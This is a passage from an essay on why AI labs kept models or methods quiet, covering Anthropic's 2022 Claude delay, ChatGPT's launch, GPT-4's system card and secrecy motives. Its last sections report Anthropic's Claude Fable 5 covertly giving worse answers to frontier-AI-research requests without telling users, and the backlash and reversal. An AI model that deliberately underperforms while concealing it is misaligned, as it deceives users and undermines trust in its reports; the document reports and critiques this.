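The delay may not have achieved even that. In an online discussion in 2023, one critic wrote that news of Claude's abilities had leaked to OpenAI employees. The critic's best guess, given a probability of only about 30 percent, was that OpenAI had developed ChatGPT largely because somebody there had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude. If the guess is right, Anthropic helped to start the race without getting the benefits of a launch. Another participant replied that OpenAI still chose to release ChatGPT, and that building something a competitor hears about speeds up AI less than releasing it with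 a lot of publicity.

During the extra months, Anthropic continued testing Claude and used it for safety research, which did not require public access. It does not seem to have used the time to persuade other labs or governments to agree on rules for releasing chatbots. Such an agreement might have kept the delay from ending as soon as one lab released one.

The delay cost Anthropic much more than anyone could have known in the summer of 2022. Perrigo writes that it probably cost the company billions of dollars, and Amodei told Kamath that it was "very commercially expensive" and lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI. Neither gave a calculation. An earlier launch by an unknown startup might have flopped, and Anthropic might have struggled to serve millions of users with 50 employees. The company survived the loss and sold Claude to businesses, often inside software that people already used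 at work. Singh put its value at $1.5 trillion by the time it went public.

Amodei also called the decision a "one-time overhang". An overhang is unused potential that somebody can later exploit to make sudden progress. He seems to have meant that Anthropic had an ability the public hadn't seen, and could hold it back only until another lab showed something similar. After ChatGPT, holding back the same kind of product would have gained nobody any time.

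### A signal with a small audience

The delay also showed that Anthropic meant what it said about safety, according to *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 report by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner for CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University.

Their subject was costly signals, which they defined as statements or actions for which the sender will pay a price if it backs down or breaks its word. They distinguished four ways in which a signal can be costly:

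- **Tying hands:** making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to abandon.
- **Sunk costs:** paying at the start, for example by building test facilities.
- **Installment costs:** agreeing to something that will keep costing money in future.
- **Reducible costs:** paying up front, with a chance to earn some of it back.

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner treated the Claude delay as an installment cost because Anthropic gave up possible future revenue. They wrote that by waiting until another company had released a similarly capable product, Anthropic showed it was willing to avoid the frantic corner-cutting that ChatGPT appeared to spur. In their view, Anthropic accepted the loss to promote better industry norms and did not plan to recover it through a larger market share.

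Any company can say that it cares about safety without giving anything up. But if it gives up more money than a company interested only in profit would, it probably cares about something else as well. The billions that Anthropic is thought to have lost through the delay would meet this test, but the loss Amodei could have expected in the summer of 2022 meets it less clearly, because no chatbot of this kind had yet attracted a mass audience. He knew that a launch might bring fame and fortune, and the strength of the signal depends on how likely he thought that was.

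The delay also fits the general definition only loosely, because the definition concerns what someone loses by giving up, while Anthropic's losses came from continuing to wait. It had made no public promise to hold Claude back, so it could have launched at any time in 2022 without embarrassment.

A larger problem is that almost nobody saw this signal of restraint while it could have affected the race. An outsider in October 2022 couldn't tell a company that was holding back a chatbot from one that didn't have one. Anthropic could have reassured OpenAI only by revealing that it had a strong chatbot ready to release, and that news might have made OpenAI hurry.

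Perrigo found that once Anthropic explained its decision, many people concerned with AI safety gave Amodei more credit than they gave other lab leaders. That reputation probably helped Anthropic recruit staff and be taken seriously in Washington, but it came too late to influence anyone's choices in 2022.

*Decoding Intentions* had few readers at first, and Gwern called it "a paper no one read" in a comment that Willison (2023) reposted. Gwern thought Altman had used its passage on Anthropic as a pretext for trying to remove Toner from OpenAI's board, not long before the board briefly fired Altman in November 2023. Far more people learned of Anthropic's restraint from news coverage of that dispute than from the paper.

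### Did Anthropic promise to stay behind the frontier?

In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3, by some measures the most capable AI system available to the public. The release shocked some people who had followed the company, because they believed it had promised never to release the most capable system.

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, was one of them. People who read a comment of his that later disappeared say he understood Anthropic to have a policy of not advancing the frontier. Gwern reported a similar impression from his conversation with Amodei in October 2022, but he understood that Anthropic would still train models at or beyond the frontier for safety research. It would release only second-best models to the public, and would wait for somebody else to release a better one before catching up. A critic of the company has since written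 that a former FTX executive, another early investor, came away believing much the same.

Anthropic employees have disputed that the company promised to stay behind the frontier. One who joined in 2023, and had been close to the AI safety community since before Anthropic existed, said they had basically never heard of such a promise until Claude 3 came out. According to this employee, people at the company did talk about thinking carefully before releasing models, but always made clear that these were general thoughts about strategy. Other employees told a critic at a social event that staying behind the frontier had never been an explicit commitment, though it might have been the company's practical priority a couple of years earlier. Another critic said that a different member of staff had privately described the idea as widespread in 2022, but the employee who joined in 2023 disputed that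 account of the conversation.

Anthropic employees had talked about staying near the front but not at it, but nobody has produced a written promise to do so. *Core views* doesn't contain one, although a reader in 2023 could have mistaken its explanation of Claude's launch for a rule. Anthropic wrote that the gap between Claude and the best public systems had become "smaller", which implies Claude was still somewhat ahead. Some readers noticed this at the time and asked how it fitted with what employees had told them.

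Anthropic's behaviour before 2024 was consistent with Gwern's version. It held back the first Claude until after ChatGPT's release, and Claude 2 was weaker than OpenAI's GPT-4. But Anthropic's record would have been the same if it couldn't build a better model than OpenAI.

Critics also objected that Anthropic had told potential investors something different, namely that it hoped to get too far ahead for anyone to catch up. Gwern replied that both statements could be true, because a lab could be far ahead in private and release only what it needed to match its rivals. This would discourage newcomers from spending billions on a contest they would probably lose. Others doubted that investors would put up that much money for a company that had bound itself to sell an inferior product.

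Amodei most likely described a strategy in 2022 that several listeners took as a commitment. That would still be a serious failure of communication, because one of the listeners was investing in the company partly because of what he said. He may instead have meant it as a commitment and changed his mind. The evidence consists of private conversations that people described long afterwards, so it can't show which happened.

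One defender of Anthropic argued that releasing Claude 3 was not a major boost to the race, because it came out a year after GPT-4 and was only slightly better on selected tests. Others answered that competitors react to being overtaken, even by a small margin.

### The race to the top

By 2024 Amodei was making a different argument about competition. He told Perrigo he wanted to start a "race to the top", in which Anthropic competes in the market while following stricter safety rules, to pressure its rivals into adopting similar ones. The main example was Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a pledge not to release models above certain levels of ability until it had strong enough safety measures. Amodei hoped competitors would copy the policy and governments would eventually make it law.

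He explained the idea by comparing the 2022 decision to a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by acting selfishly but both end up worse off if they do. With invented numbers, Anthropic's results might look like this, where a higher number is better for it:

| | Other lab waits | Other lab releases |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic waits** | 3 | 1 |
| **Anthropic releases** | 4 | 2 |

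Anthropic scores one point more by releasing than by waiting, whatever the other lab does. If the other lab faces the same choice, both release and get 2 points each, although they would have got 3 each if both had waited. In 2022 Anthropic waited while OpenAI released, so Anthropic got 1 point.

Amodei wanted to change the payoffs. If customers or regulators punished a hasty release by 2 points, the bottom row would fall to 2 and 0. Waiting would then be the better choice in either column, so a lab wouldn't need unusual restraint to be careful.

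This plan requires Anthropic to be a serious competitor, since a company with no customers can't put commercial pressure on anyone. The commentator Leicht argues more generally in *Anthropic Against Itself* that a company has to stay at the frontier to be relevant to any conversation, particularly if it lacks the wealth of a tech giant. Anthropic has made a similar argument, saying that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have "safety-focused labs at the frontier" than to leave the field to less careful developers. The user kouteiheika quoted that statement on the forum Hacker News to mock it, and thought the real danger was that the rich and powerful would monopolise the technology.

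Anthropic's second argument for being at the frontier is about evidence. It expected some of the most serious dangers to appear only in very capable models, so a lab without such models couldn't study them or prove to others that they were real. Amodei told Perrigo that if making AI safe turned out to be nearly impossible, he would want to take very strong evidence of this to the government. He didn't think such a warning would be credible yet.

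The argument about evidence justifies training powerful models, but it doesn't by itself justify releasing them, and in 2022 Anthropic had trained one without releasing it. Releasing models matters because it helps fund the training of later ones. Amodei said Claude 3 had cost somewhere between $30 million and $300 million to train. He expected frontier models in 2024 to cost around $1 billion, and the trend pointed to about $10 billion for the generation after that. A $580 million funding round could support a small company that held back its best model for a few months, but it couldn't pay for those later models, and few investors would fund them without a product to sell.

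Critics say that by building frontier models, Anthropic adds to the pressure to race that it wants to reduce. The net effect depends on whether rivals respond more to its safety rules or to its products. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies after Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which is some evidence for the race to the top. It is much harder to tell whether they also trained or released models sooner because Claude was catching up with them.

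The pledges were also voluntary. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research organisation, warned in 2024 that the process "could easily fall by the wayside to the profit motive". In February 2026, Tech Newsday reported that Anthropic had revised its policy and removed a binding commitment to halt development in certain circumstances.

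## Can a quiet launch slow competitors down?

While Anthropic held off releasing Claude, OpenAI let anyone use ChatGPT but said little about it. OpenAI published a blog post on launch day, 30 November 2022, and Altman called the chatbot "an early demo of what's possible" in a Twitter thread that Willison (2025) reposted. The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024) reports that the team called it a "low-key research preview".

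In the blog post, OpenAI (2022) said it wanted users' feedback and acknowledged that ChatGPT sometimes gave plausible but false answers, used too many words, and guessed what an unclear question meant instead of asking. VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly* covered the chatbot alongside a new model for developers from the same family.

That family was GPT-3.5, an updated version of GPT-3, and developers could already pay to use it through OpenAI's online service. For *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, Heaven (2023) interviewed four people who had worked on the chatbot. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, said ChatGPT was "not a fundamentally more capable model" than what the company had before. John Schulman, a co-founder, said the models hardly differed on standard tests. Brockman later told Forbes that nobody at the company had been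 "that enamored by it".

OpenAI was modest about ChatGPT mainly because its staff didn't think they had made a big advance. There is little sign that they meant to avoid provoking competitors. The people Heaven interviewed described checking whether ChatGPT was more factual than earlier models and whether it refused harmful requests, but none mentioned considering how other companies might react.

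ChatGPT's launch was so quiet that many OpenAI employees missed it, including some who worked on safety. Willison (2023) quotes an account from The Atlantic in which staff who knew about the launch bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000. ChatGPT reached 1 million users within five days, and STVP's *The Possibilities of AI* (2024) puts it at 100 million active users two months after launch.

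### Why ChatGPT didn't stay quiet

OpenAI didn't need to advertise ChatGPT because users spread the word themselves. Anyone with a web browser could try it for free, judge its answers within a minute, and post a screenshot. Schulman remembers his Twitter feed filling up with these screenshots. GPT-3 had also become famous through users' posts, but those users needed access to a service for developers.

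By a rough calculation, the size of ChatGPT's announcement mattered little. If the number of users grew at a steady rate from 1 million on day 5 to 100 million on day 60, it doubled about every eight days. If an even quieter launch had attracted a tenth as many people at first, and they had told others at the same rate, ChatGPT would have reached any given size about four weeks later. The real delay would probably have been shorter, because growth in the first few days was faster than this.

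OpenAI also stopped being quiet almost immediately. Brockman announced on Twitter that ChatGPT had reached a million users. By early March 2023, the company had signed a multibillion-dollar deal with Microsoft and an alliance with the consulting firm Bain.

Besides, OpenAI had played down the technology, which researchers at rival companies could already test for themselves in GPT-3.5. The news to them and their bosses was how many people wanted to talk to such a model once somebody made it easy. In The Singju Post's *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, Altman says that what mattered was "the usability of it", meaning both the interface and the training on human feedback.

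Altman was surprised that nobody else had built a chatbot with OpenAI's model first. In a January 2023 interview, published as *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, he said that OpenAI had offered the model to developers for about ten months and kept trying to get them to build one. One reader replied that OpenAI had long forbidden most of the interesting uses of chatbots. If so, OpenAI's rules may have unintentionally delayed the rush into chatbots by months, which would have slowed competitors more than the modest launch did.

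### What the forecasters predicted

OpenAI launched GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 and published the *GPT-4 System Card*, which described the model's dangers and what the company had done about them. In section 2.12, headed "Acceleration", OpenAI gave racing as a reason for caution, which it had never done in its announcements about GPT-2.

OpenAI defined acceleration risk as the risk of racing that leads to "a decline in safety standards, the diffusion of bad norms, and accelerated AI timelines". Accelerated timelines mean that powerful AI arrives sooner. These harms can occur separately. A launch could lead rivals to release models sooner without lowering their safety standards, or it could lead them to skip safety tests on models they would have released at the same time anyway. OpenAI cited the race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman as background and quoted the Charter's passage on racing.

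According to the card, acceleration risk was one of the reasons OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before the launch. It had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and started recruiting outside experts that month to look for flaws. (People who quoted the card on a forum soon after it came out gave the figure as eight months. A footnote says that some of the safety work began before the six months.)

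OpenAI's wait had several purposes, so outsiders can't tell how much of it, if any, the company added to avoid a race. One forum commenter pointed out that if OpenAI had waited 12 months, it could have described the whole period as testing.

GPT-4 wasn't completely hidden before its release. Early in 2023, Microsoft introduced a chatbot for its search engine Bing, and many people correctly assumed that it ran on a version of GPT-4. While OpenAI was holding GPT-4 back, partly out of concern about racing, it also released ChatGPT, which ran on a weaker model and set off a rush of investment.

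OpenAI recruited what it called expert forecasters to predict how the GPT-4 launch might affect acceleration risk. It chose them for their record in forecasting competitions, where organisers compare predictions with what happens. OpenAI didn't say in the GPT-4 system card whether the forecasters knew much about AI companies.

OpenAI asked forecasters how changes to the GPT-4 launch, including its timing, its communication strategy and how OpenAI would make money from the model, would affect "concrete indicators" of acceleration risk. The GPT-4 system card doesn't name the indicators, but suitable ones might be the date of a rival's next release or the amount investors put into new labs.

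The forecasters predicted that several changes would reduce acceleration, and the card names two of them:

- delaying the launch by a further six months
- communicating more quietly than OpenAI had when it launched GPT-3

In the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI qualified the idea that a quieter launch would reduce acceleration risk. It had learned from "recent deployments" that quiet communication can have a limited effect, especially when a launch involves "novel accessible capabilities", meaning new abilities that people can easily try. The card doesn't name ChatGPT, but no other recent launch fits the description so well.

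GPT-3 is also an odd benchmark for how loud a launch is, because OpenAI had hardly publicised it and users created most of the excitement. If OpenAI had been even quieter about GPT-4 but let as many people try it, users could have created similar excitement again.

A separate evaluation looked at GPT-4's effect on international stability. OpenAI concluded that the model would most likely have an effect by increasing demand for competing products in other countries. It listed several conditions that could speed things up:

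- government policies on innovation
- informal alliances between states
- scientists passing on know-how that nobody has written down
- existing export control agreements

The finding about demand matters to the argument about silence because a company abroad can notice that its own customers want something like GPT-4 without knowing how GPT-4 works. OpenAI could have kept every technical detail secret and still had this effect. Export controls may be on the list because a country that can't buy a technology has more reason to develop its own, although the card doesn't explain why.

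### What the system card leaves out

The card doesn't report how many forecasters took part, how much they disagreed, or whether they made their predictions before or after ChatGPT came out. The timing matters a lot because, before ChatGPT, a forecaster could reasonably have expected a quiet launch to attract little attention.

The GPT-4 System Card also doesn't give the size of any predicted effect. A delay that would "reduce acceleration" might mean that rivals catch up a week later or a year later. OpenAI would have given up six months of income from GPT-4 either way, so readers can't tell whether the delay it turned down would have been worth the lost income.

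A forecaster's good record gives only limited support to predictions like these, because they can't be checked the way election forecasts can. OpenAI could launch GPT-4 only once, so nobody can find out what would have happened if it had waited until September 2023. OpenAI acknowledged that its approach to forecasting acceleration was still experimental.

The card doesn't explain what OpenAI did with the advice, but the company didn't wait another six months. One forum commenter guessed that the company had already waited a long time and saw little benefit in waiting longer, but criticised it for the gap between its stated fears and its actions.

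OpenAI's record on communication was mixed. In the January interview, Altman dismissed the rumours about GPT-4 and said that people were "begging to be disappointed and they will be". OpenAI also kept the details of GPT-4's training secret. But on launch day it announced that the model performed at a human level on some difficult professional and academic tests, and it had partner companies ready to build products with it. A competitor deciding whether to spend more would have found that very persuasive.

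Altman had an argument against long delays. He said in the same interview that the most responsible approach was to release AI very gradually, so that people and institutions could get used to it while the stakes were low. Otherwise a lab might one day "drop a super powerful AGI in the world all at once". On this view, waiting another six months would have given competitors less reason to hurry, but the public would have faced a bigger jump when the model came out. He also promised that OpenAI would release technology "much more slowly than people would like". He didn't say how to choose between the two risks, and the card has no guidance on it either.

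### Hiding, playing down and withholding

Hiding a method, playing down a launch and withholding a product can all look like "keeping quiet", but they keep different things from competitors.

| What the lab does | What competitors can still learn | What usually ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Hides the method | What the model can do and how many people want it | A rival works out the method, or staff change jobs |
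| Plays down the launch | Anything that users can see for themselves | Users tell other people |
| Withholds the product | Very little, unless somebody leaks it | Another lab launches something similar |

OpenAI sold access to GPT-4 without disclosing how it had built the model, so rivals knew what they had to match but had to work out how on their own.

Playing down a launch works best when people can't easily try the model, as with GPT-3 in its first six weeks. Even then, specialists at rival labs could read the paper the day it came out. So a modest announcement may delay attention from journalists and investors, but it is unlikely to hide the result from researchers who could copy it.

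Withholding the product, as Anthropic did with Claude, also prevents competitors from learning how popular it would be, which is what ChatGPT taught them.

### Releasing a model to discourage rivals

On 1 October 2022, two months before ChatGPT launched, Altman emailed OpenAI's board a proposal to slow competitors by building a language model and giving it away. The model would be roughly as capable as GPT-3, and people could run it on their own computers. The email became public through the lawsuit *Musk v. Altman*, and Willison (2026) reproduces the passage.

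Altman wanted OpenAI to release a model before "Stability or someone else" did. Stability AI, a startup, had released a free image generator that August. Altman wrote that OpenAI's release would help discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models, and that it "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded". Sutskever also worried about open source that year and texted colleagues to complain that OpenAI was treating it as a side show.

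A free model can discourage newcomers because it takes away the market for their first product. An investor who might have funded a new model like GPT-3 has much less reason to do so if anyone can download one for free. If OpenAI had stayed silent, a newcomer would still have had that opportunity. But a release can also convince investors that a more ambitious model would succeed.

An example with invented numbers shows both effects. Suppose one startup wants $10 million to build a model like the one OpenAI might release. Investors think the model has a 50 percent chance of working and would earn $30 million if it did, so its expected profit is 0.5 × 30 − 10, or $5 million. Another startup wants $50 million to build a much better model that would earn $200 million if it worked, but investors give it only a 20 percent chance.

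OpenAI then releases its free model. The first startup's product would now earn only $6 million, even though investors are 90 percent sure it would work. The release also leads investors to raise the second startup's chances to 40 percent.

| Startup's project | Expected profit before the release | Expected profit after it |
|---|---|---|
| A model like the free one | $5 million | −$4.6 million |
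| A much better model | −$10 million | $30 million |

In this example, the release stops the imitator but leads investors to fund the more dangerous competitor. Altman's proposal was less likely to backfire this way. GPT-3 was already more than two years old and several companies had built models as large, so releasing another model of that standard would have taught investors very little.

The plan still assumes that newcomers are aiming for roughly the level of the free model and want to make money from the model itself. A government that wants a model under its own control, or a volunteer group that wants to study one, may not be satisfied with OpenAI's. Newcomers could also build on the free model, which would make it cheaper for them to enter the market. And OpenAI would have to keep releasing better models as the technology improved, or its releases would stop deterring newcomers.

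Even if a quiet launch had worked, it would have slowed only some competitors. OpenAI would have kept building larger models, and so would Google, which didn't depend on outside investors. Altman doesn't mention safety in the passage, and any company would like its potential rivals to have trouble raising money. His public position in the January interview was different. He said that competition was good "at least until we get to AGI" and that he hoped, to some degree, that AI would become a cheap commodity.

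OpenAI didn't carry out the plan in time to test it. Meta released LLaMA, a family of small language models, to researchers in February 2023, and copies soon spread online. OpenAI didn't release its next downloadable language models until August 2025.

ChatGPT gives some indirect evidence about Altman's reasoning, because it was also free and about as good as anything a new startup could have offered. Users couldn't download it, though, so it left room for companies that wanted to offer open models. Heaven reported that ChatGPT had set off "yet another gold rush", with companies and investors around the world putting money into language models. If a free product generally made it harder for new efforts to get funded, investors should have become more cautious after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

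## Was fear of a race the real reason for the silence?

Altman's October 2022 idea of giving away a model would have made it harder for newcomers to raise money. That might have appealed to someone who feared a race, but also to someone who wanted fewer competitors. Either motive could also explain most of the labs' silence.

A lab could have at least five motives for secrecy besides fear of a race. It might want to keep a commercial lead, prevent misuse, or stop foreign governments from stealing its work. It might fear ridicule from other researchers, or want the attention that comes from seeming to have something too dangerous to show.

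### What each motive would lead a lab to do

These motives often lead to the same decision, but each should also lead to some behaviour that the others wouldn't.

| Motive | Telltale behaviour | Decision that fits | Decision that doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding a race | Hiding impressive results even when showing them would earn money | Anthropic held back Claude in 2022 | OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper |
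| Keeping a commercial lead | Showing off results but hiding methods | OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 and kept its code | OpenAI published its scaling laws |
| Preventing misuse | Restricting who can use a model, then relaxing if little abuse turns up | OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages | OpenAI guarded strategy papers that no spammer could use |
| Stopping theft by states | Securing files that it never meant to publish | OpenAI staff wrote strategy papers on a computer with no network connection | OpenAI published GPT-3's layer counts and learning rates |
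| Avoiding ridicule | Saying little while the evidence is thin, then publishing once it is strong | OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper | OpenAI published "AI and Compute" in 2018 |
| Attracting publicity | Announcing that it is withholding something | OpenAI announced that it was withholding the full GPT-2 | Anthropic didn't announce Claude in 2022 |

Fear of ridicule and fear of a race would both keep a lab quiet while most researchers doubt that scaling works. If the lab then got a result that would convince the doubters, it would publish immediately if it was tired of being laughed at, but would be more careful with that result than with any other if it feared a race. OpenAI published such a result with GPT-3. The timing fits fear of ridicule better than fear of a race, though there's little direct evidence that ridicule worried anyone there.

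Some of the matches are weak. A computer with no network connection keeps out rival companies as well as foreign spies. The GPT-2 announcement attracted a lot of attention, but OpenAI also said it wanted people to discuss how to release such models, and it couldn't have started that discussion in secret.

Fear of a race explains Anthropic's delay of Claude better than any other motive, but it explains little of what OpenAI withheld. From GPT-3 onwards, OpenAI mostly behaved like a company protecting its lead.

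### What OpenAI left out of the GPT-4 paper

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains very little about how the company built the model. It describes GPT-4 as a transformer trained partly on public data, such as internet data, and partly on data licensed from other companies, then trained further with human feedback. It doesn't give the model's size, the hardware, the compute, the make-up of the training data or the training method. OpenAI said it withheld these details because of "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of models like GPT-4. Less than three years earlier, it had published many of the same details for GPT-3.

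OpenAI was much more open about scaling itself. Before GPT-4 had finished training, the company predicted its final loss on a collection of OpenAI's own computer code. It did so by fitting a formula to much smaller models:

$$L(C) = aC^b + c$$

This is Kaplan's formula from 2020 with a constant $c$ added for the loss that would remain however much compute a developer used. The older formula had no such constant, so it implied that the loss could fall towards zero. None of the small models used more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI's prediction, made shortly after the training run began and without using any results from it, was very accurate.

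The company also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems, this time using models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were good for every group except the easiest, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

This was valuable news for a company deciding whether to pay for a huge model. Suppose it planned to spend $100 million on a training run. At the same price per operation, a model with a ten-thousandth of the compute would cost $10,000, so the company could hope to forecast the result before committing the money. But it would first have to develop training methods as predictable as OpenAI's, and OpenAI didn't explain how it had done that. The graphs gave compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's total, so readers could see that the curve held but not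 how much compute GPT-4 had used.

A lab that mainly feared drawing in competitors would have cut these pages first. OpenAI argued for including them on safety grounds, saying that developers need to predict what a model will be able to do before they train it. It hoped that others would start registering such predictions too. That argument may have been sincere, but the paper also reported that GPT-4 scored around the top 10 percent on a simulated bar exam, while GPT-3.5 scored around the bottom 10 percent. As a whole, the paper advertised the results and left out the methods, as a company protecting a commercial lead would.

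The day after GPT-4 launched, Sutskever said safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side" for OpenAI's secrecy about the model. Vincent, who quotes him in *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*, an article for The Verge, also reports him saying that GPT-4 had taken nearly everyone at OpenAI a very long time to build and that many companies wanted to do the same thing. Sutskever expected safety to become a more important reason once people could easily use such models to do great harm. Kahn (2023), in *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe for producing magic'*, likewise reports that OpenAI was keeping quiet mainly so that commercial rivals couldn't quickly copy its achievement.

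Sutskever's safety reason was about misuse, and he didn't mention racing. In the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI did give racing as one reason for taking six months before the launch. So the company was thinking about races in March 2023, but it cited them to explain when it released the model, not why it hid the model's size.

His answer is good evidence because it was unflattering to OpenAI. The company had already published a more flattering reason alongside the commercial one, and he could have emphasised that instead. He also gave his answer soon after OpenAI made the decision.

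His account of the past is less reliable. Asked why OpenAI had stopped sharing its research, he told Vincent, "Flat out, we were wrong." But in 2016 he had told Musk privately that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, so he had expected at least some of this change for years.

Critics mostly objected to the decision and said less about the motive. Ben Schmidt, a vice president at the company Nomic AI, said people couldn't judge where GPT-4 would fail without knowing what was in its training data. He compared it to a self-driving car that had never been trained in snow. William Falcon, who ran the software company Lightning AI, said OpenAI had every right to make a business decision, but that this one set a "bad precedent" and left outside researchers unable to suggest fixes. Jess Whittlestone, of the British think tank the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, thought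 OpenAI's reasons were good, but she objected to a company making such decisions alone and wanted independent bodies to have a larger role. OpenAI had offered only to give more technical details to outsiders who could advise it on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

Some people suspected a legal motive. Much of the web text that language models learn from is probably under copyright, and artists and the photo agency Getty Images were already suing companies that made image generators. When Vincent asked about this, Sutskever replied that "training data is technology" and that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason it withheld the number of parameters. He didn't answer when asked whether he could rule out pirated material. Fear of lawsuits was at most an additional reason, because it would explain why OpenAI hid the data but not why it hid the parameter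 count or the number of chips, which are of no use to a copyright holder.

### How Anthropic limited Claude Fable 5

By 2026, AI models had become useful for building other AI models, so a lab could also slow its rivals by limiting what its model would do for them. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the most capable model it had ever offered to everyone, on 9 June 2026, about a week after filing confidentially to go public. The model had filters for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers. When a filter caught a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and Anthropic told the user.

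Anthropic treated help with frontier AI development differently. This covered work such as building the systems that train large language models or designing AI chips. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but it would do so less well, and the user wouldn't know. Anthropic disclosed this in a paragraph of a 319-page safety document. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, preserves the original wording, which Anthropic has since replaced. It listed three possible methods:

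- changing the user's prompt
- adding numbers to the model's internal calculations to steer its behaviour
- retraining a small part of the model

Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, or three requests in 10,000, and fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations.

Anthropic's stated reason, in its *System Card* (2026), was concern about "accelerating the overall pace of AI development", though it was unsure how serious the risk was. The company didn't want to help other developers build systems as dangerous as its own with weaker safeguards. Its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models. Anthropic argued that a technical limit would also stop the people most willing to break that rule.

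Anthropic had expressed the same concern four months earlier, in a February 2026 risk report, before anyone had complained about Fable 5. The report described how Anthropic's work might speed up other developers, who could train on Claude's outputs, learn from leaks, or work out Anthropic's methods by studying the model. Anthropic's commercial success could also attract more investment to AI, and its orders for computing power could lead suppliers to build more.

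Anthropic also listed reasons why faster progress might reduce the danger. Democracies might keep their lead over authoritarian governments. Very advanced AI might arrive while hardware was still scarce enough to prevent an even faster jump. Developers might still be using today's training methods, which Anthropic considered less likely than some alternatives to produce AI with dangerous goals. Anthropic concluded it wasn't obvious whether speeding up AI raised or lowered the overall risk. A company preparing an excuse would have had little reason to publish the arguments against it, so the concern was probably real, though that doesn't make it the main reason for the limits.

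The February document also supports the critics' case, because it named commercial success as a way of speeding up AI. Anthropic still released the strongest public model in the world, which is a very effective way to attract investment to the field. It chose to limit the help its rivals' engineers could get, and that limit cost it almost nothing in sales.

### The backlash and the reversal

Researchers found the paragraph within hours. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that Anthropic was mixing reasonable safety policies with "quietly rolled-out market entrenchment tactics". He thought the company was entitled to restrict cybersecurity and biology openly, and asked why it hadn't handled AI research the same way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, is quoted in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits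 on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) as saying that the policy of "secret sabotage" gave far more weight to the argument that labs had hyped AI safety to justify behaving like monopolists.

Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, suggested a harder test of Anthropic's sincerity. He argued that a lab that wants to slow the frontier down should stop using its own top model for frontier research and let everyone else use it. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes him as saying, "By definition, this means the frontier doesn't advance."

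Howard is right that Anthropic was slowing others and not itself, since its own staff used the same underlying model for research and engineering. But his rule could make a race more dangerous. The other labs would catch up, and in the race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a leader with a smaller lead takes fewer precautions. The frontier would also advance as soon as one of those labs overtook the leader.

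Anthropic backed down the day after the launch and said it would make the limits visible. Opus 4.8 would answer flagged requests, and users would be told each time. Developers who connect their own software to Claude would get a refusal with a reason. "We made the wrong tradeoff," the company said, and apologised. By 11 June it had rewritten the safety document.

Anthropic said it kept the limit secret because it wanted to launch quickly (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*). People can keep testing a visible filter until they find a way around it, so it has to be very robust, which takes time. A hidden limit can be narrower and affect fewer innocent users.

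This is plausible as engineering, because someone trying to get past a filter learns from every refusal but learns much less from an answer that has been made slightly worse. But one forum writer wondered why Anthropic hadn't also hidden its limits on cyberattacks and biology, where determined attackers could do more harm. Anthropic's statement implies that it had spent its time making those filters robust and hadn't finished the one for AI research. If so, the company was hurrying to launch a model even though it was worried about the pace of AI.

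Anthropic stopped keeping the restriction secret but left it in place, and gave more reasons for it. It told Quiroz-Gutierrez that it limited such requests partly because its terms of service banned building competing systems, a ban it called standard in the industry. It also cited national security, saying it didn't want foreign adversaries to use Claude to improve their chips. The company had also defended the restriction as a way to avoid speeding up AI, and it gave all three reasons within three days.

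In one section of the safety document, Anthropic calls the limits "competitive use safeguards". The name suggests a competitive motive, but it may only describe the kind of use the limits block. Publicity is easier to rule out as a motive, since a company looking for attention wouldn't have put the news in one paragraph of such a long document.

### When the sincere motive is also the convenient one

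Leaders who sincerely believe their lab is more careful than its competitors will see anything that keeps it ahead as good for safety, including hiding its methods and refusing to help rivals with their research. A lab that cares only about profit would do the same, so outsiders cannot infer a lab's motive from either decision. Its leaders may not be able to tell what their own motive is, because people are slow to question a belief that makes them rich. Even if they are sincere, they may be wrong about being more careful.

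People in a company can also support the same decision for different reasons, as OpenAI's leaders did when they agreed to build GPT-3 in one huge step. Such a decision has no single real reason, so it's more useful to ask what would have happened without one of the motives. If OpenAI had not feared a race in March 2023, it would probably still have hidden GPT-4's size, because Sutskever's commercial reason was enough. Without that fear in 2022, Anthropic would have had much less reason to hold Claude back after it finished testing. The restriction on Fable 5 is harder to judge. Anthropic might well have enforced its ban on competing models anyway, but its concern about the pace of AI could also have been enough by itself.

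### Why costly decisions are better evidence

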